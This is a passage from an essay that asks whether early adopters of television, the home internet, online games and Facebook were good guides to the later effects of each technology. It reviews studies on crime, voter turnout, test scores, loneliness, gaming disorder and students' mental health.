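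In both groups, larceny (theft without force or a break-in) rose after television arrived, whether the researchers used city or state figures. They found no consistent effect on violent crime, burglary or car theft. This pattern does not fit the idea that viewers were copying what they saw, because crime shows portrayed violence much more often than larceny. Hennigan and colleagues tentatively suggested that advertisements and programmes about comfortable families left some viewers feeling deprived. If so, surveys of prosperous early owners would have been a poor way to detect the effect.

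Freakonomics, the popular economics series, reports a different result over a longer period. Cities that got television early had about the same rate of violent crime as late ones beforehand, but twice the rate by 1970. Each additional year of television during childhood was associated with 4% more arrests for property crime later in life and 2% more for violent crime. The short-term and long-term findings could both be true if television mainly affected children, who would not appear in crime figures for another decade or more. But the early cities were also larger and richer, and many other factors could have caused their crime rates to diverge from those of late cities during the 1960s, so the twofold difference in violent crime is weak evidence on its own.

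**Voting.** Counties that got television early had higher turnout even before television could have affected it. In the 1940 election, average turnout was 73% in counties that would get television before 1945 and 55% in those that would get it in 1952 or later. A simple comparison of these counties would therefore have seemed to support the early commentators who thought television would improve democracy, one of whom predicted an "infinite broadening of the democratic process".

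Gentzkow therefore looked at how turnout changed in each county after television arrived. He also used the fact that television signals travel about 100 miles. Newton County, Indiana, was entirely rural, with 27 people per square mile, but got television early because it was within range of Chicago. Comparing counties like Newton with rural counties far from a big city separates the effect of television from the effects of other changes in large, rich places.

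Television lowered turnout in years without a presidential race by about two percentage points per decade. Gentzkow's preferred estimate is that by 1970 it had reduced this turnout by 5.6 points outside the South, half of the total decline since the 1950s. Other reasonable estimates range from 4.1 to 9.5 points, and he advises caution about the exact size. The estimated effect in presidential years was smaller and could have been zero.

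The likely reason is that people switched from newspapers and radio to a medium with less political news. Until 1963 the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted 15 minutes, and its coverage was mostly national. In a 1952 survey, people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates, especially those for Congress. Gentzkow also found that newspaper circulation per head fell sharply after television arrived. Coffin had found little sign of such a decline among the well-educated New Yorkers he studied, although his figures for people with less schooling suggested one.

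Canadian evidence supports this explanation. Until 1958 each Canadian district could receive either public or private television, but not both. Bühler and Dickens (2024) found that turnout fell only in the districts with public television, whose news was national. Private stations carried more local news. The first owners' experience would therefore have predicted later turnout only where later owners received the same kind of programmes.

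**Children's test scores.** Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007), in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, used the same differences in timing to study whether television had harmed young children. They had 1965 test results for more than 300,000 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12. In a city where television arrived in 1954, the twelfth-graders had spent their preschool years without it, while the sixth-graders had had it all their lives. In a city where it arrived in 1948, both groups had grown up with it. If television did harm, the older pupils should have done better relative to the younger ones in the 1954 city than in the 1948 city.

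Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that an additional year of television before school raised average test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, an effect that could not be distinguished from zero. Their data ruled out a reduction of more than about 0.03 standard deviations. By comparison, the Perry preschool programme, an experiment with children from poor families, raised scores by about 0.25 standard deviations per year. They stress that their result covers only the long-run effects of preschool viewing, and only the programmes of the 1950s.

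The average combines different effects in different families. Television raised verbal, reading and general-knowledge scores most among children whose mothers had not finished high school, who spoke another language at home, or who were not white. For children with highly educated parents, the effect was smaller and may have been negative. The effect depends on what television replaces, which could be a bedtime story in one home and very little in another. In 1949, 8% of people with a high school degree had a television, compared with 4% of people without a degree. A careful study of the first owners' children might well have found slight harm and led to advice against television, even though it helped many of the children whose families bought sets later.

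### The town that got television in 1973

By the 1970s, almost everyone in North America had television, but one small Canadian town still had no reception. The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues, who called the town "Notel", measured its residents just before broadcasts began in 1973 and again afterward, as McMillen describes in *The Town Without Television*. They also studied two similar towns that already had television, which helped them separate its effects from changes happening everywhere.

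The Notel study became influential as evidence that television draws people away from community life. The economist Benjamin Olken points out that it was the only study the political scientist Robert Putnam could cite to show cause and effect when he argued in 2000 that television had weakened American communities. But one town is weak evidence for a claim about a whole country. Notel's residents were also very late users, who started with the polished programmes of the 1970s and knew that everybody else already had television.

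Olken's own work on the Indonesian island of Java covers many more places. He found that villages that could receive one more television channel had about 7% fewer social groups, and that adults took part in fewer of them. This is the opposite of the sociable effect the American pioneers reported. Both findings could be right, because the first household in a village to buy a set gains visitors, but the village may lose its clubs once most people have one.

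### Heavy viewers and the "mean world"

Once television had reached nearly every home, American researchers could no longer compare places with and without it, so many compared heavy viewers with light ones. George Gerbner, a communications scholar, used this approach to develop cultivation theory, which holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the real world as television portrays it. *Violence Profile No. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) drew on surveys of the public and an analysis of 1,674 programmes, most of them full of violence. Heavy viewers were more likely than light viewers to regard the world as dangerous and other people as untrustworthy, which Gerbner called the "mean world syndrome".

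Unlike the first set owners, the heavy viewers of the 1970s were poorer and less educated on average than light viewers, and poorer people often have good reason to fear crime. In a 1979 Toronto study, Doob and Macdonald found that heavy viewing no longer predicted fear of crime once they accounted for the level of crime in each person's neighbourhood.

In 1980 and 1981 the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed the national survey data that Gerbner had used. Gerbner's team had usually adjusted for one characteristic at a time, such as age or education. When Hirsch adjusted for several together, the differences between heavy and light viewers largely disappeared. He also separated people who watched no television from the light viewers, with whom Gerbner had grouped them. The non-viewers were more fearful than the light viewers, and people who watched for eight hours or more a day were less fearful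 than other heavy viewers. If television were making people fearful, fear should have risen steadily with viewing.

Gerbner's team replied that television pulls different groups towards a shared outlook, so it might make some people more fearful and others less, with little change on average. They also argued that light viewers live among heavy viewers and absorb the same ideas, so comparing the two groups would understate the effect. Both replies could be correct, but they make the theory hard to test with the only kind of data Gerbner had. Gentzkow and Shapiro had the same difficulty when they ignored the licence freeze and compared pupils who watched a lot of television in 1965 with pupils who watched little. Television appeared to significantly raise or significantly lower test scores, depending on which characteristics they adjusted for.

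### What the first owners could have told a forecaster

The first owners were a good guide to which activities television would replace. In the Duane Jones survey, 92% of owners said they listened to the radio less, 81% went to the cinema less, 59% read fewer books, 49% read magazines less and 24% spent less time on newspapers. Radio and cinema did lose a large part of their audience. The survey's method was poor, since it relied on people's memories and on owners who had replied to television offers, but the effects were large enough to show up anyway.

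The size of television's effect on cinema-going was much harder to predict. Attendance fell by about a fifth in Coffin's first survey, of 274 Long Island families in 1948, but by more than three-quarters in Videotown. A cinema owner who read both could have expected business to shrink a little or almost vanish, and the recovery of 1955 would have added to the confusion.

The effects that later worried people most were largely absent from the early owners' answers. If television lowers voter turnout by about 0.2 percentage points a year, a survey that followed 1,000 owners would find two fewer voters after the first year, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. No survey at the time could detect crimes that the toddlers of 1950 would commit in 1970. The way people watched also changed. The first sets stood in living rooms and brought families together, and one Videotown housewife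 told an interviewer that her husband now drank at home instead of going to the tavern every night. By 1972 Bogart was describing a shift from family viewing to people watching alone in a bedroom or den.

Evidence of some effects came early, but evidence of others came decades too late to be useful as a warning. The film trade had the results of Coffin's Long Island survey by December 1948, when very few American homes had a set. Canadian Film Weekly (1948) printed them alongside the view of some film executives that television would eventually bring cinemas more customers. The evidence on larceny came out in 1982 and the evidence on turnout in 2006. For turnout, at least, the delay was avoidable. The survey showing that people in counties with television knew less about their candidates dates from 1952, when many counties did not yet have a station, so comparing the two groups then could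 have provided an early warning.

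## The home internet: an early warning that faded, 1995 to 2002

Good evidence of television's effect on voter turnout took half a century to appear, but researchers studied the effects of the home internet much sooner. In 1995 a team at Carnegie Mellon University, led by Robert Kraut and Sara Kiesler, began giving families internet access and recording what happened to them. In 1998 the team reported that using the internet made people lonelier and more depressed, but by 2001 it was reporting that most of the harm had gone.

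### How HomeNet worked

The HomeNet study gave computers and free internet accounts to 256 people in 93 families. According to Zinberg's article *Bad News From Cyberspace?* in the Times Higher Education Supplement, none of them had owned a computer before. The team found the families through four high school journalism programmes and four community organisations. They were early users, since the number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, but they were not enthusiasts who had bought access themselves. Selection on gains is therefore less of a worry than with the first television owners.

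The families still chose how much time to spend online, so selection effects were possible. To reduce them, the researchers gave participants questionnaires before they went online and again in May 1997, and checked whether heavy users had changed more than light users who began at the same level. Software recorded everyone's hours online. Participants who were lonelier or more depressed at the start did not go on to use the internet more.

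*Internet Paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) reported on 169 people in 73 of the households during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families and keep in touch with fewer people. They also became lonelier and more stressed, and had more symptoms of depression. The paradox was that they used the internet mostly to communicate, which is usually good for people.

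The effects were small. Harmon (1998), in the New York Times article *Researchers Find Sad, Lonely World in Cyberspace*, reported the average change for each weekly hour online. Depression rose by 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and loneliness by 0.02 points on a scale of about the same length. People also lost 2.7 members of their social circle, which averaged 66 people.

Kiesler described the effect as linear, with no safe level of use. On that assumption, ten hours a week online would raise someone's depression score by 0.3 points, a tenth of the whole scale, and make them lose 27 of their 66 friends and acquaintances. The second figure is hard to believe. The linear estimate may have held for people who were online for an hour or two a week, but it was a poor basis for predicting the effects of heavier use.

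### The headlines and the critics

Press coverage went further than the paper. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sad, Lonely World of Internet Users* collected some of the headlines, including "Net Growth Fuels Depression" from ABCNews.com. HomeNet had compared people who used the internet a lot with people who used it less. ABC's headline turned this comparison into a forecast of what would happen as more people went online, which the study had not tested.

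By mid-September, critics' objections were the subject of a New York Times column, Caruso's *Critics Pick Apart Study on Internet and Depression* (1998). Many critics complained that HomeNet had no control group of similar people who stayed offline. HomeNet had recruited one, but Zinberg reports that its members got bored and dropped out. Columbia University's *Online blues?* repeats a joke that living in Pittsburgh might get more depressing every year, but that would not explain why heavy users fared worse than light users, who lived there too.

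A more serious objection is that something else may have changed in the heavy users' lives during the study. A teenager who falls out with friends might feel lonely and also spend more evenings online. The first questionnaire could not have recorded the quarrel, because it had not happened yet.

Several participants were surprised when Harmon told them the findings. One, a rabbi named Alvin Berkun, said the internet had been "a way of being connected", but that his wife sometimes resented the time he spent on it. In a Q&A published by the Markle Foundation, which helped fund the study, Kraut argued that people can describe what they get from the internet but cannot easily report what they give up for it. If so, asking heavy users how a technology has affected them is a poor way to find this kind of harm.

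The researchers were also more cautious about the future than the newspapers were. Kraut doubted that the results would be the same in a different era, with more isolated people or with different services. Kiesler wanted to know whether the harm would fade as people became "less enamored of the Internet".

### The follow-up

The early warning did fade. The team surveyed the families again in February 1998, two to three years after they first went online. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, a book chapter that Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues wrote in 2001, analysed the 208 people who had completed at least two of the three surveys.

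Heavier internet use was associated with an increase in depressive symptoms during the first period, which ended in May 1997, but with a decrease during the second. Loneliness also rose with use in the first period but was unrelated to it in the second. Over the full two to three years, heavy users did not lose more of their social circle than light users or cut back more on talking to their families.

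Only stress still rose with internet use. Kraut told USA Today that the internet might be "just another thing on their to-do list", according to Carnegie Mellon News' *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (2001). The team also suspected that people had more messages to deal with.

The follow-up cannot show whether the improvement lasted, because the last survey came less than a year after the one before it. Magazine reading in Videotown had also recovered once television's novelty wore off, but it later fell again.

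### An experiment that started too late

The team had meanwhile begun a second study, of people in the Pittsburgh area who had recently bought a computer or a television. The researchers meant to include a true experiment, comparing two groups over the following year. They offered free internet service to a randomly chosen half of the households that had bought a computer, and gave the other half $225 instead.

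Within six months, 84% of the households without the free service had got online anyway, compared with 94% of those with it. Because the groups differed by only ten percentage points, comparing them would have shown about a tenth of the internet's effect. Detecting so small a difference would have taken roughly a hundred times as many households as a trial in which one group had access and the other had none, so the team gave up on the experiment and went back to comparing heavier and lighter users.

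The television buyers were somewhat useful for comparison, because only 28% of them had internet access after six months. But they had chosen to buy a television when other people were buying computers, so they could not replace a randomly chosen control group. The team could probably have found plenty of families willing to wait a year for the internet in 1995, but few computer owners would have been willing to by 1998.

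Published accounts give different sizes for this second study. Kiesler and colleagues count 446 people in 216 households, which includes everyone eligible to take part. The journal article *Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2002) reports on 406, most likely the people who completed at least two of the three surveys, the minimum needed to measure change.

### Who gained from going online

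This time the results were mostly good. People who used the internet more saw their social circles grow, near home and far away. They spent more time face to face with friends and family, trusted other people more and were in better spirits. But they also became more stressed, knew less about Pittsburgh and were less keen to stay there. The associations were mostly weak, and the team tested so many outcomes that a few would probably have looked significant by chance.

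The averages also hid a split among users. The researchers had set out two opposing hypotheses about who would benefit from the internet. The "rich get richer" hypothesis was that sociable people gain most, because they use the internet to see more of their friends and make new ones. The "social compensation" hypothesis was that shy or isolated people gain most, because they can find company online that they lack elsewhere. On this view, people with good friends might even end up worse off if they neglect those friends for weaker relationships with strangers.

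The results favoured the first hypothesis. Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely and gained self-esteem, while introverts who used it more became lonelier and lost self-esteem. *Internet Paradox Revisited* reports the same pattern for people with more and less social support, but the evidence for this is weaker, because in the chapter's analysis social support made a significant difference to only two outcomes, one of which was computer skill.

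*The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness*, a later study of older adults, found that the literature had not clearly established whether loneliness leads people to socialise online more or less.

### Why the harm might have faded

One explanation is that the families learned to use the internet better, or tired of its less rewarding parts. Berkun's daughter Rebecca, who was 17, told Harmon that she had at first spent an hour or more a day online, much of it in teenage chat rooms, until the conversations "got kind of old". If this were the whole explanation, people who got online in 1998 should also have had a bad first year, but on average the second study found no sign of one. Nor does longer experience always reduce harm. In a trial of ChatGPT users that Kraut helped to run, reported in Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and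 Increases Social Interaction* (2026), giving up AI assistants reduced loneliness most among those who had used ChatGPT longest.

The harm may also have faded because the families' friends came online. In 1995 few of them had access, so the families often used email and chat rooms to talk with strangers or people far away. Kiesler had pointed to this obstacle in 1998, before the team announced that the harm had faded, which makes the explanation more credible than one proposed afterwards.

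But a later study suggests that having few friends online is not enough to make internet use harmful. *The Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide* describes HomeNetToo, in which researchers gave computers and internet access to 117 adults in a low-income community in the American Midwest and logged their use for 16 months. Many of these people probably had few friends online, like the Pittsburgh families in 1995. They spent an average of 43 minutes a day on the internet, yet it had no measurable effect on their well-being or social lives. Perhaps it did little to their friendships because they hardly used it to talk to anyone, sending only about three emails a week. A sample of 117 could also have missed effects as small as HomeNet's.

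*Internet Paradox Revisited* favors a broader explanation, that the internet itself had become "a more hospitable place". Instant messaging and AOL's buddy lists made it easier for users to keep up with people they already knew, and they could find far more useful information about health, money and local events.

Finally, the first sample may have been unusual. The original families had stronger social ties than most people and so had more to lose. This could explain why HomeNet found harm when the second study did not, but unless the original finding was partly a fluke, it cannot explain why the harm faded among the same families.

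These explanations are hard to separate because the families were gaining experience while the internet itself was changing. By February 1998 they had two or three years' experience, and many more people were online than when they started. Some families had started a year after the others, but a one-year difference among 208 people was too little to tell the explanations apart.

The obvious remedy is to compare newcomers in 1995 with similar newcomers in 1998, but the second study had fewer teenagers, minority households and computer novices, and the researchers didn't encourage people to use the internet or help them with it. They also relied on participants' own estimates of their use, which matched the automatic records only moderately well where both existed. Kiesler and colleagues thought the changing internet was probably the main reason the results changed, since the original families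 and the new sample were both doing well by 1998. That is reasonable, but the team could have tested the idea by recruiting the same kind of beginners every year.

### HomeNet as a forecast

The 1998 warning failed to predict the direction or size of the later effects. Neither of the later samples became lonelier overall with more use, and in the second study social circles grew with use. Because the analysis of both samples compared individuals, it would have missed any loss of companionship that affected users and non-users alike.

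HomeNet did better on stress than on loneliness and depression, which made the headlines in 1998. Stress rose with internet use in the original study, the follow-up and the second study, though not in HomeNetToo. The researchers were less successful at guessing who was at risk. Kiesler had suggested that the internet might be a lifesaver for people with nobody around them, but introverts fared worse than extraverts.

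Total hours online may also have been the wrong thing to measure. Kiesler and Kraut later worked on a national survey that followed 740 people between 2000 and 2002 (Bessière, Pressman and colleagues, 2010, *Effects of Internet Use on Health and Depression*). Looking up health information daily, rather than three to five days a week, was associated with slightly more depressive symptoms later, by 0.11 standard deviations. The same difference in how often people used the internet to keep in touch with friends and family was associated with 0.07 standard deviations fewer. People already worried about their health may have been more likely to look things up, so the first association doesn't necessarily mean that the websites did harm. Still, a study that combined the two activities could have found almost no association with depressive symptoms.

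*Internet Paradox* came out in September 1998, when nearly 70 million American adults were online. The survey that would show the harm fading had taken place seven months earlier, but its results did not become widely known until 2001. For three years, the public had a warning that was already out of date when it was published. Shaw and Gant's *In Defense of the Internet* (2002) partly blamed the 1998 study for what it called decidedly negative public opinion of the internet.

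The harm had faded among the Pittsburgh families before the public heard about it. This is therefore very unlikely to be a case where a warning looks wrong because people acted on it and prevented the harm.

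## Online games: the heaviest players and everyone else, 1999 to 2026

HomeNet's families averaged only a few hours a week online, so Kraut and Kiesler could learn little about people who go online all evening, every evening, as many players of the first big online role-playing games did. In EverQuest, an American fantasy game that came out in 1999, players shared a world called Norrath, where they formed groups to kill monsters and win better equipment. There was always a higher level to reach, and the hardest fights needed dozens of people online at once. Some players called the game "EverCrack", and it had more than 400,000 subscribers at its height.

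### The first players

The researcher Nick Yee surveyed players of EverQuest and similar games for several years. *The Demographics, Motivations, and Derived Experiences of Users* (Yee, 2006) drew on answers from 30,000 people, who played for an average of 22 hours a week. Teenagers and middle-aged people played for about the same number of hours. Half of players had full-time jobs, and 61% had at some point played for ten hours or more without a break, according to Game Developer's *Unmasking the Avatar*. Slashdot's *New MMO Survey Discusses Addiction, Perspective* reported that about 40% considered themselves addicted.

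These figures could be too high, because keen players are easier to recruit. *Respondent Demographics* (Yee, 2002) reported an average of 24 hours a week, but many of the answers had come through an EverQuest fan site that put the survey at the top of its news page for a weekend. In 2008 Dmitri Williams, Yee and Scott Caplan published better data from a survey of about 7,000 players of the sequel, EverQuest II, which they had linked to the game company's records of each person's play. These players averaged about 26 hours a week, so recruiting through fan sites had probably not inflated the earlier average by much. However, the 2008 survey offered a virtual weapon as a reward for taking part, which may also have appealed most to devoted players.

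The EverQuest II players were slimmer than the average American adult but more likely to report a diagnosis of depression. The survey questioned players only once, so it could not establish whether the game caused depression or depressed people were more likely to play it.

The most alarming stories came from South Korea, where fast home connections and cheap internet cafés made online games a mass pastime earlier than elsewhere. Lineage, a role-playing game in which large alliances fight over castles, came out there in 1998, as did the American strategy game StarCraft, which became a televised sport. In 2005 a 28-year-old man collapsed and died in Daegu after playing StarCraft for about 50 hours with few breaks. Newspapers around the world reported the death, and there were a few similar cases. These cases proved that a person could play to the point of collapse, but not how often this happened,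 because newspapers don't report on the millions of people who play for two hours and then stop.

Another reason the 40% figure is hard to interpret is that EverQuest players meant different things by "addicted." Some used the word fondly and saw no reason to stop playing. Others described leaving a small child in front of the television all day, or no longer answering the door to friends. Both groups would count as addicted in a survey that relies on players' own answers, but only the second has what doctors would call problematic use.

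### How heavy play became a diagnosis

In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association added internet gaming disorder to DSM-5, its manual of mental disorders, as a condition that needed further study. It noted that much of the evidence came from Asian countries and concerned young men. The manual proposed nine criteria, and a person who meets at least five of them within a year may have the disorder:

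- thinking about games much of the time
- feeling irritable, anxious or sad when unable to play
- needing to play for longer and longer
- trying to cut down and failing
- losing interest in other hobbies
- carrying on despite knowing that games are causing problems
- deceiving other people about how much one plays
- playing to escape a bad mood
- risking or losing a relationship, a job or an education because of games

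Many later scales for problematic use of social media and chatbots borrow from this list, so its weaknesses matter beyond games. It resembles the criteria for addiction to gambling and drugs, and some items fit an absorbing hobby just as well. A devoted amateur pianist may think about music all day, practise for longer every year, drop other hobbies, grow irritable on holiday without a piano and play to cheer up after a bad day. This pianist would meet five criteria without being harmed. DSM-5 also requires significant impairment or distress, but a questionnaire that only counts symptoms can fail to check for either.

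The World Health Organization went further and made gaming disorder a full diagnosis in ICD-11, the edition of its disease classification that member states adopted in 2019. Under this definition, the person has lost control over playing, gives games increasing priority over other activities, and continues despite the damage. The pattern must also seriously impair the person's life, normally for at least 12 months, so heavy play alone does not qualify. Even so, Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021), in *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, point out that many experts consider the evidence for the definitions and the diagnostic tools too weak for clinical use.

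Neither set of criteria specifies a number of hours. But *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) notes that the text accompanying the DSM-5 criteria describes people who play for at least 30 hours a week. The average EverQuest II player played about four hours a week less than that. If 30 hours a week were a reliable sign of disorder, a large share of the game's players would have been ill, including many who had full-time jobs.

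### Laws for children

In 2011, before gaming disorder was an official diagnosis, South Korea banned children under 16 from playing online games between midnight and 6 a.m. The ban ended at the start of 2022. By then many children had moved to games on phones, which the ban did not cover.

In 2019 China limited how long people under 18 could play online games, and in 2021 it cut the limit to three hours a week, one hour at a time on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. David Zendle and colleagues examined Chinese play records in 2023 and found no evidence that the 2019 limit had reduced heavy play. Their data did not identify which players were children, so the limit might have reduced play among some children without changing the total much.

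Both governments restricted children, but most respondents to the early surveys were adults. The average age in Yee's surveys was about 26. There are good reasons to worry more about children, who have less control over their impulses and more schooling to lose, but these reasons did not come from studying the first players.

### How common gaming disorder is now

Estimates of the prevalence of internet gaming disorder vary widely. *Global Prevalence of Internet Gaming Disorder* (Poon, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine meta-analyses, each combining the results of several surveys. Their estimates ranged from 3.05% to 12%, with a median of 6.2%. The individual surveys behind the lowest estimate ranged from 0.16% to 21.76%, according to *Prevalence and Correlates of (Internet) Gaming Disorder among Young Adults in Singapore*.

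Much of this variation depends on whom researchers survey. Poon and colleagues found a median rate of 8.2% in samples of gamers and 3.1% in samples of the general population, which include people who never play. *Problematic Gaming during COVID-19 Pandemic*, one of the nine meta-analyses, found 10% among undergraduates and 2% in the general population. *Prevalence and Factors Associated with Gaming Disorder in Latin America* notes that estimates also tend to be higher when the sample is small or includes adolescents, or when the questionnaire sets a low threshold. The stricter ICD-11 definition may produce lower estimates. A study that applied it to 560 people in China and the UK found a rate of 1.8%.

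Most of these surveys use questionnaires to identify people who might have the disorder, rather than doctors' diagnoses. For the general public, 2% or 3% is therefore a more sensible starting point than the 6.2% median, which mixes samples of gamers, students and everyone else. All these figures are far below the 40% of early role-players who called themselves addicted, although people can use that word without meeting any clinical definition.

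Even a rare disorder can harm many people, however. Poon and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.87 billion players worldwide. If only 1% of them had gaming disorder, that would be about 29 million people, some seventy times EverQuest's peak number of subscribers. At the 8.2% found in samples of gamers, it would be 235 million. A health ministry should take even the lower number seriously, and would be wrong to dismiss the first players' troubles because the average player is fine. But it should not assume that games caused all of these cases. Some people play compulsively because they are already depressed, and might have turned to something else without games.

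### What publishers' records show about ordinary players

Until recently, nearly all research on games and mental health relied on players' own estimates of how long they played, which are poor. Among EverQuest II players, the correlation between estimated and recorded time was only 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match. To get better data, researchers at the University of Oxford persuaded game publishers to share records of play and to email their customers a survey.

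Johannes and colleagues obtained usable records for 471 players of Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville, a cartoon shooting game, and 2,756 players of Animal Crossing: New Horizons, a game about life on an island. People who had played more in the previous two weeks felt slightly better. Each additional ten hours of play was associated with well-being that was 0.10 standard deviations higher in the shooting game and 0.06 higher in Animal Crossing. At the Animal Crossing rate, it would take between three and a half and six hours of play a day to produce a difference large enough for someone to notice. Contented people may also play more, so the study cannot show that playing improved well-being.

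Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues then followed players over time in *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (2022). They combined six weeks of records from seven games with three surveys of 38,935 players, and tested whether people felt different after playing more than usual. An extra hour a day raised mood by about 0.03 points on a 13-point scale, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.09 to a rise of 0.16. Life satisfaction fell by 0.04 points on an 11-point scale. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. They calculated that a typical player would need to play ten more hours every day to notice a difference in mood.

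This is good evidence about ordinary play, but weaker evidence about the heavy play that caused alarm. The average player Yee studied spent a little over three hours a day on role-playing games. In the seven-game study, only 2.6% of the recorded daily averages were above three hours, though participants may have played other games as well. The researchers also discarded sessions of more than ten hours because these can be logging errors, but most of the early role-players had played for that long at least once. Between 0.1% and 3% of the people invited took part, and those who later dropped out were less satisfied with their lives. Participants had been playing games for a median of 23 years, so anyone made miserable by games would probably have quit long before.

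Two studies with more devoted players still found no harm on average. PsyPost's *Extensive gaming shows no harm to adult psychological well being* describes one that tracked adult Xbox players in Britain and the US for three months. The other, which Ballou and colleagues cite, followed high-intensity players of the shooting game Rainbow Six Siege and found no link between playing time and quality of life. Heavy play by itself therefore seems to do most adults little damage, though the average effect could be near zero even if one player in fifty were seriously harmed.

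The newest studies of play records have not settled the matter. The 2025 study by Ballou and colleagues covered 703 American adults and 150 Nintendo games, and found no link between playing time and well-being over periods from an hour to a year. The result was formally inconclusive because these people played so little. More than half had not opened any of the recorded games in the previous two weeks, and even the top tenth averaged only an hour a day. People who thought that games fitted well with their work, friendships and routines reported better well-being, but people in good spirits may judge their own habits more kindly.

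The strongest evidence of cause and effect comes from Japan, where shops short of consoles during the pandemic held lotteries for the right to buy one. Because the lotteries were random, comparing winners with losers avoids selection effects. *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020-2022* (2024) used 97,602 survey responses and found that owning a console and playing more both improved mental well-being. Rahman and Egami put the gain from winning a lottery for a Nintendo Switch at 0.2 standard deviations. The additional benefit shrank for people who played more than three hours a day, according to Scimex's *Video games may level up your mental health*.

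The lottery was close to an ideal experiment, in which a technology is offered to randomly chosen people, but everyone who entered already wanted a console. People who had no interest in one might have gained less. The pandemic also left people with fewer alternatives, so an evening of games was less likely to replace an evening with friends.

Evidence about children is thinner, because nearly all studies based on play records recruited only adults. *Concurrent Associations of Gaming Time and Problematic Gaming with Depressive Symptoms*, a 2026 study of children and adolescents, notes that most earlier research with repeated surveys measured either playing time or problematic play, but not both. Without measuring both, researchers cannot tell whether a child who plays for five hours a day is depressed because of the hours or because of losing control over playing.

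### The trade in virtual goods

Early players also inspired an economic forecast, which turned out better in some ways. In 2001 the economist Edward Castronova noticed that EverQuest players were selling one another magic swords, gold and whole characters for real money on eBay. From these prices he calculated that an hour of play produced goods worth $3.42, and that annual output per person in Norrath, the game's world, was about $2,266, between Russia's and Bulgaria's. About a fifth of the players he surveyed said that they lived in Norrath and only visited the ordinary world. These findings implied that many people would one day spend real money on things that existed only inside games, and earn it by selling them.

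Players' spending on virtual goods is now a main source of income for the games industry, and many of the most popular games cost nothing to start. Few players make a living by selling what they find. EverQuest's publisher tried to stop players from selling goods to each other for real money, and later companies took over the business by selling the goods themselves.

Spending was also uneven among the newcomers. In 2014 Swrve, a marketing company for mobile apps, reported that 0.15% of players accounted for half of the money spent inside mobile games, while almost everyone else paid nothing. That figure covers one month and one company's clients, so the exact share is unreliable, but the industry openly depends on its biggest spenders, whom it calls "whales". A forecaster who took the EverQuest traders as typical of future players would have overestimated how many people would pay and underestimated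 how much the biggest spenders would pay.

A player who bought a sword on eBay was paying to avoid the many hours it took to win one. Some companies now design games around this choice, making progress tedious unless the player pays. *The relationship between psycho-environmental characteristics and wellbeing in non-spending players* follows earlier interviews by the same team, in which people who played such games described harm to their finances, mood, work or study, sleep and social lives. Some of this harm came from time rather than money, because players who would not pay put in the hours instead, and records of spending would miss them.

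### The first players as a forecast

The warning from the early players was right about the direction of the effect for a small minority, who lose control of their play and suffer for it, but wrong for most people. The Japanese lotteries even suggest that games do the average player some good.

The forecast based on the heaviest early players was much too pessimistic about the size of the effects, partly because later players never played as much. *Open Play* (Ballou, Földes and colleagues) published the play records of several thousand people, including 326 American Xbox users who had logged about 457,000 hours over 42 months. They averaged nearly eight hours a week each, roughly a third of the EverQuest average, although some also played on other devices. Games had meanwhile become easier to play in short sessions, without the long nights people spent on EverQuest.

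The experiences of heavy early players partly indicated the kind of harm that followed. EverQuest players wrote about losing control of their play and neglecting other activities, and both are now part of the official diagnosis of gaming disorder. But focusing on people who spent too much time on a monthly subscription game did little to prepare regulators for games that take large sums from a few players.

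Yee was asking players about addiction ten years before South Korea's ban, so the warning came early enough to act on. Evidence of how far it applied to lighter players came much later. Williams and his colleagues had shown by 2008 that a publisher could share its records with researchers, but the Oxford team's first study using such records to examine well-being appeared only in 2021, the year South Korea decided to lift its ban. The *Open Play* data now include gaming disorder symptoms, measured twice, and the times of day people played. Ballou and colleagues propose using them to test whether irregular or overnight play comes before a rise in symptoms, which would give parents and doctors a better signal than total hours.

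## Social media: from college Facebook to mass use, 2004 to 2026

Almost everyone around Facebook's first users joined too, whereas most friends and colleagues of the EverQuest players Yee surveyed had not chosen to play. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted one college after another until it opened to the general public in September 2006. By September 2005 the first 100 colleges had 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates, and in early 2006 the average user logged in six times a day.

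The students are unusually useful for testing a forecast because enthusiasts and doubters joined at about the same time. As with HomeNet's families, the early users were therefore less likely to be mainly the people who stood to gain most. Researchers can also look for effects on a whole campus, including students who never opened an account.

### What happened when Facebook reached a campus

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses Facebook's staggered rollout across 775 colleges. The dates when Facebook reached each college come mostly from archived copies of the site's front page, which used to list the colleges it had admitted. The paper combines these dates with more than 430,000 answers to the National College Health Assessment, a questionnaire that asked students how often they had felt hopeless, exhausted or too depressed to function, and whether they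 were being treated for depression.

Like Coffin's study of magazine reading in Fort Wayne, the rollout study compares changes. If the share of depressed students rises by five percentage points at a college that gets Facebook between two surveys, and by three points at a college still waiting for it, the estimated effect of Facebook is the extra two points. This assumes that both colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

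Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. They estimate that it raised the share of students with depression by two percentage points, from a baseline of 25%. Anxiety rose by a similar amount, while anorexia and bulimia hardly changed.

The harm grew with exposure. Five semesters of access raised a student's chance of a recent depression diagnosis by around 32%, and of being in therapy for depression by around 50%. In HomeNet, the harm faded within two or three years, perhaps because the novelty wore off. The rollout study found no sign of a novelty effect, but it could follow students for only about two and a half years, and its authors caution that longer-term effects could be quite different.

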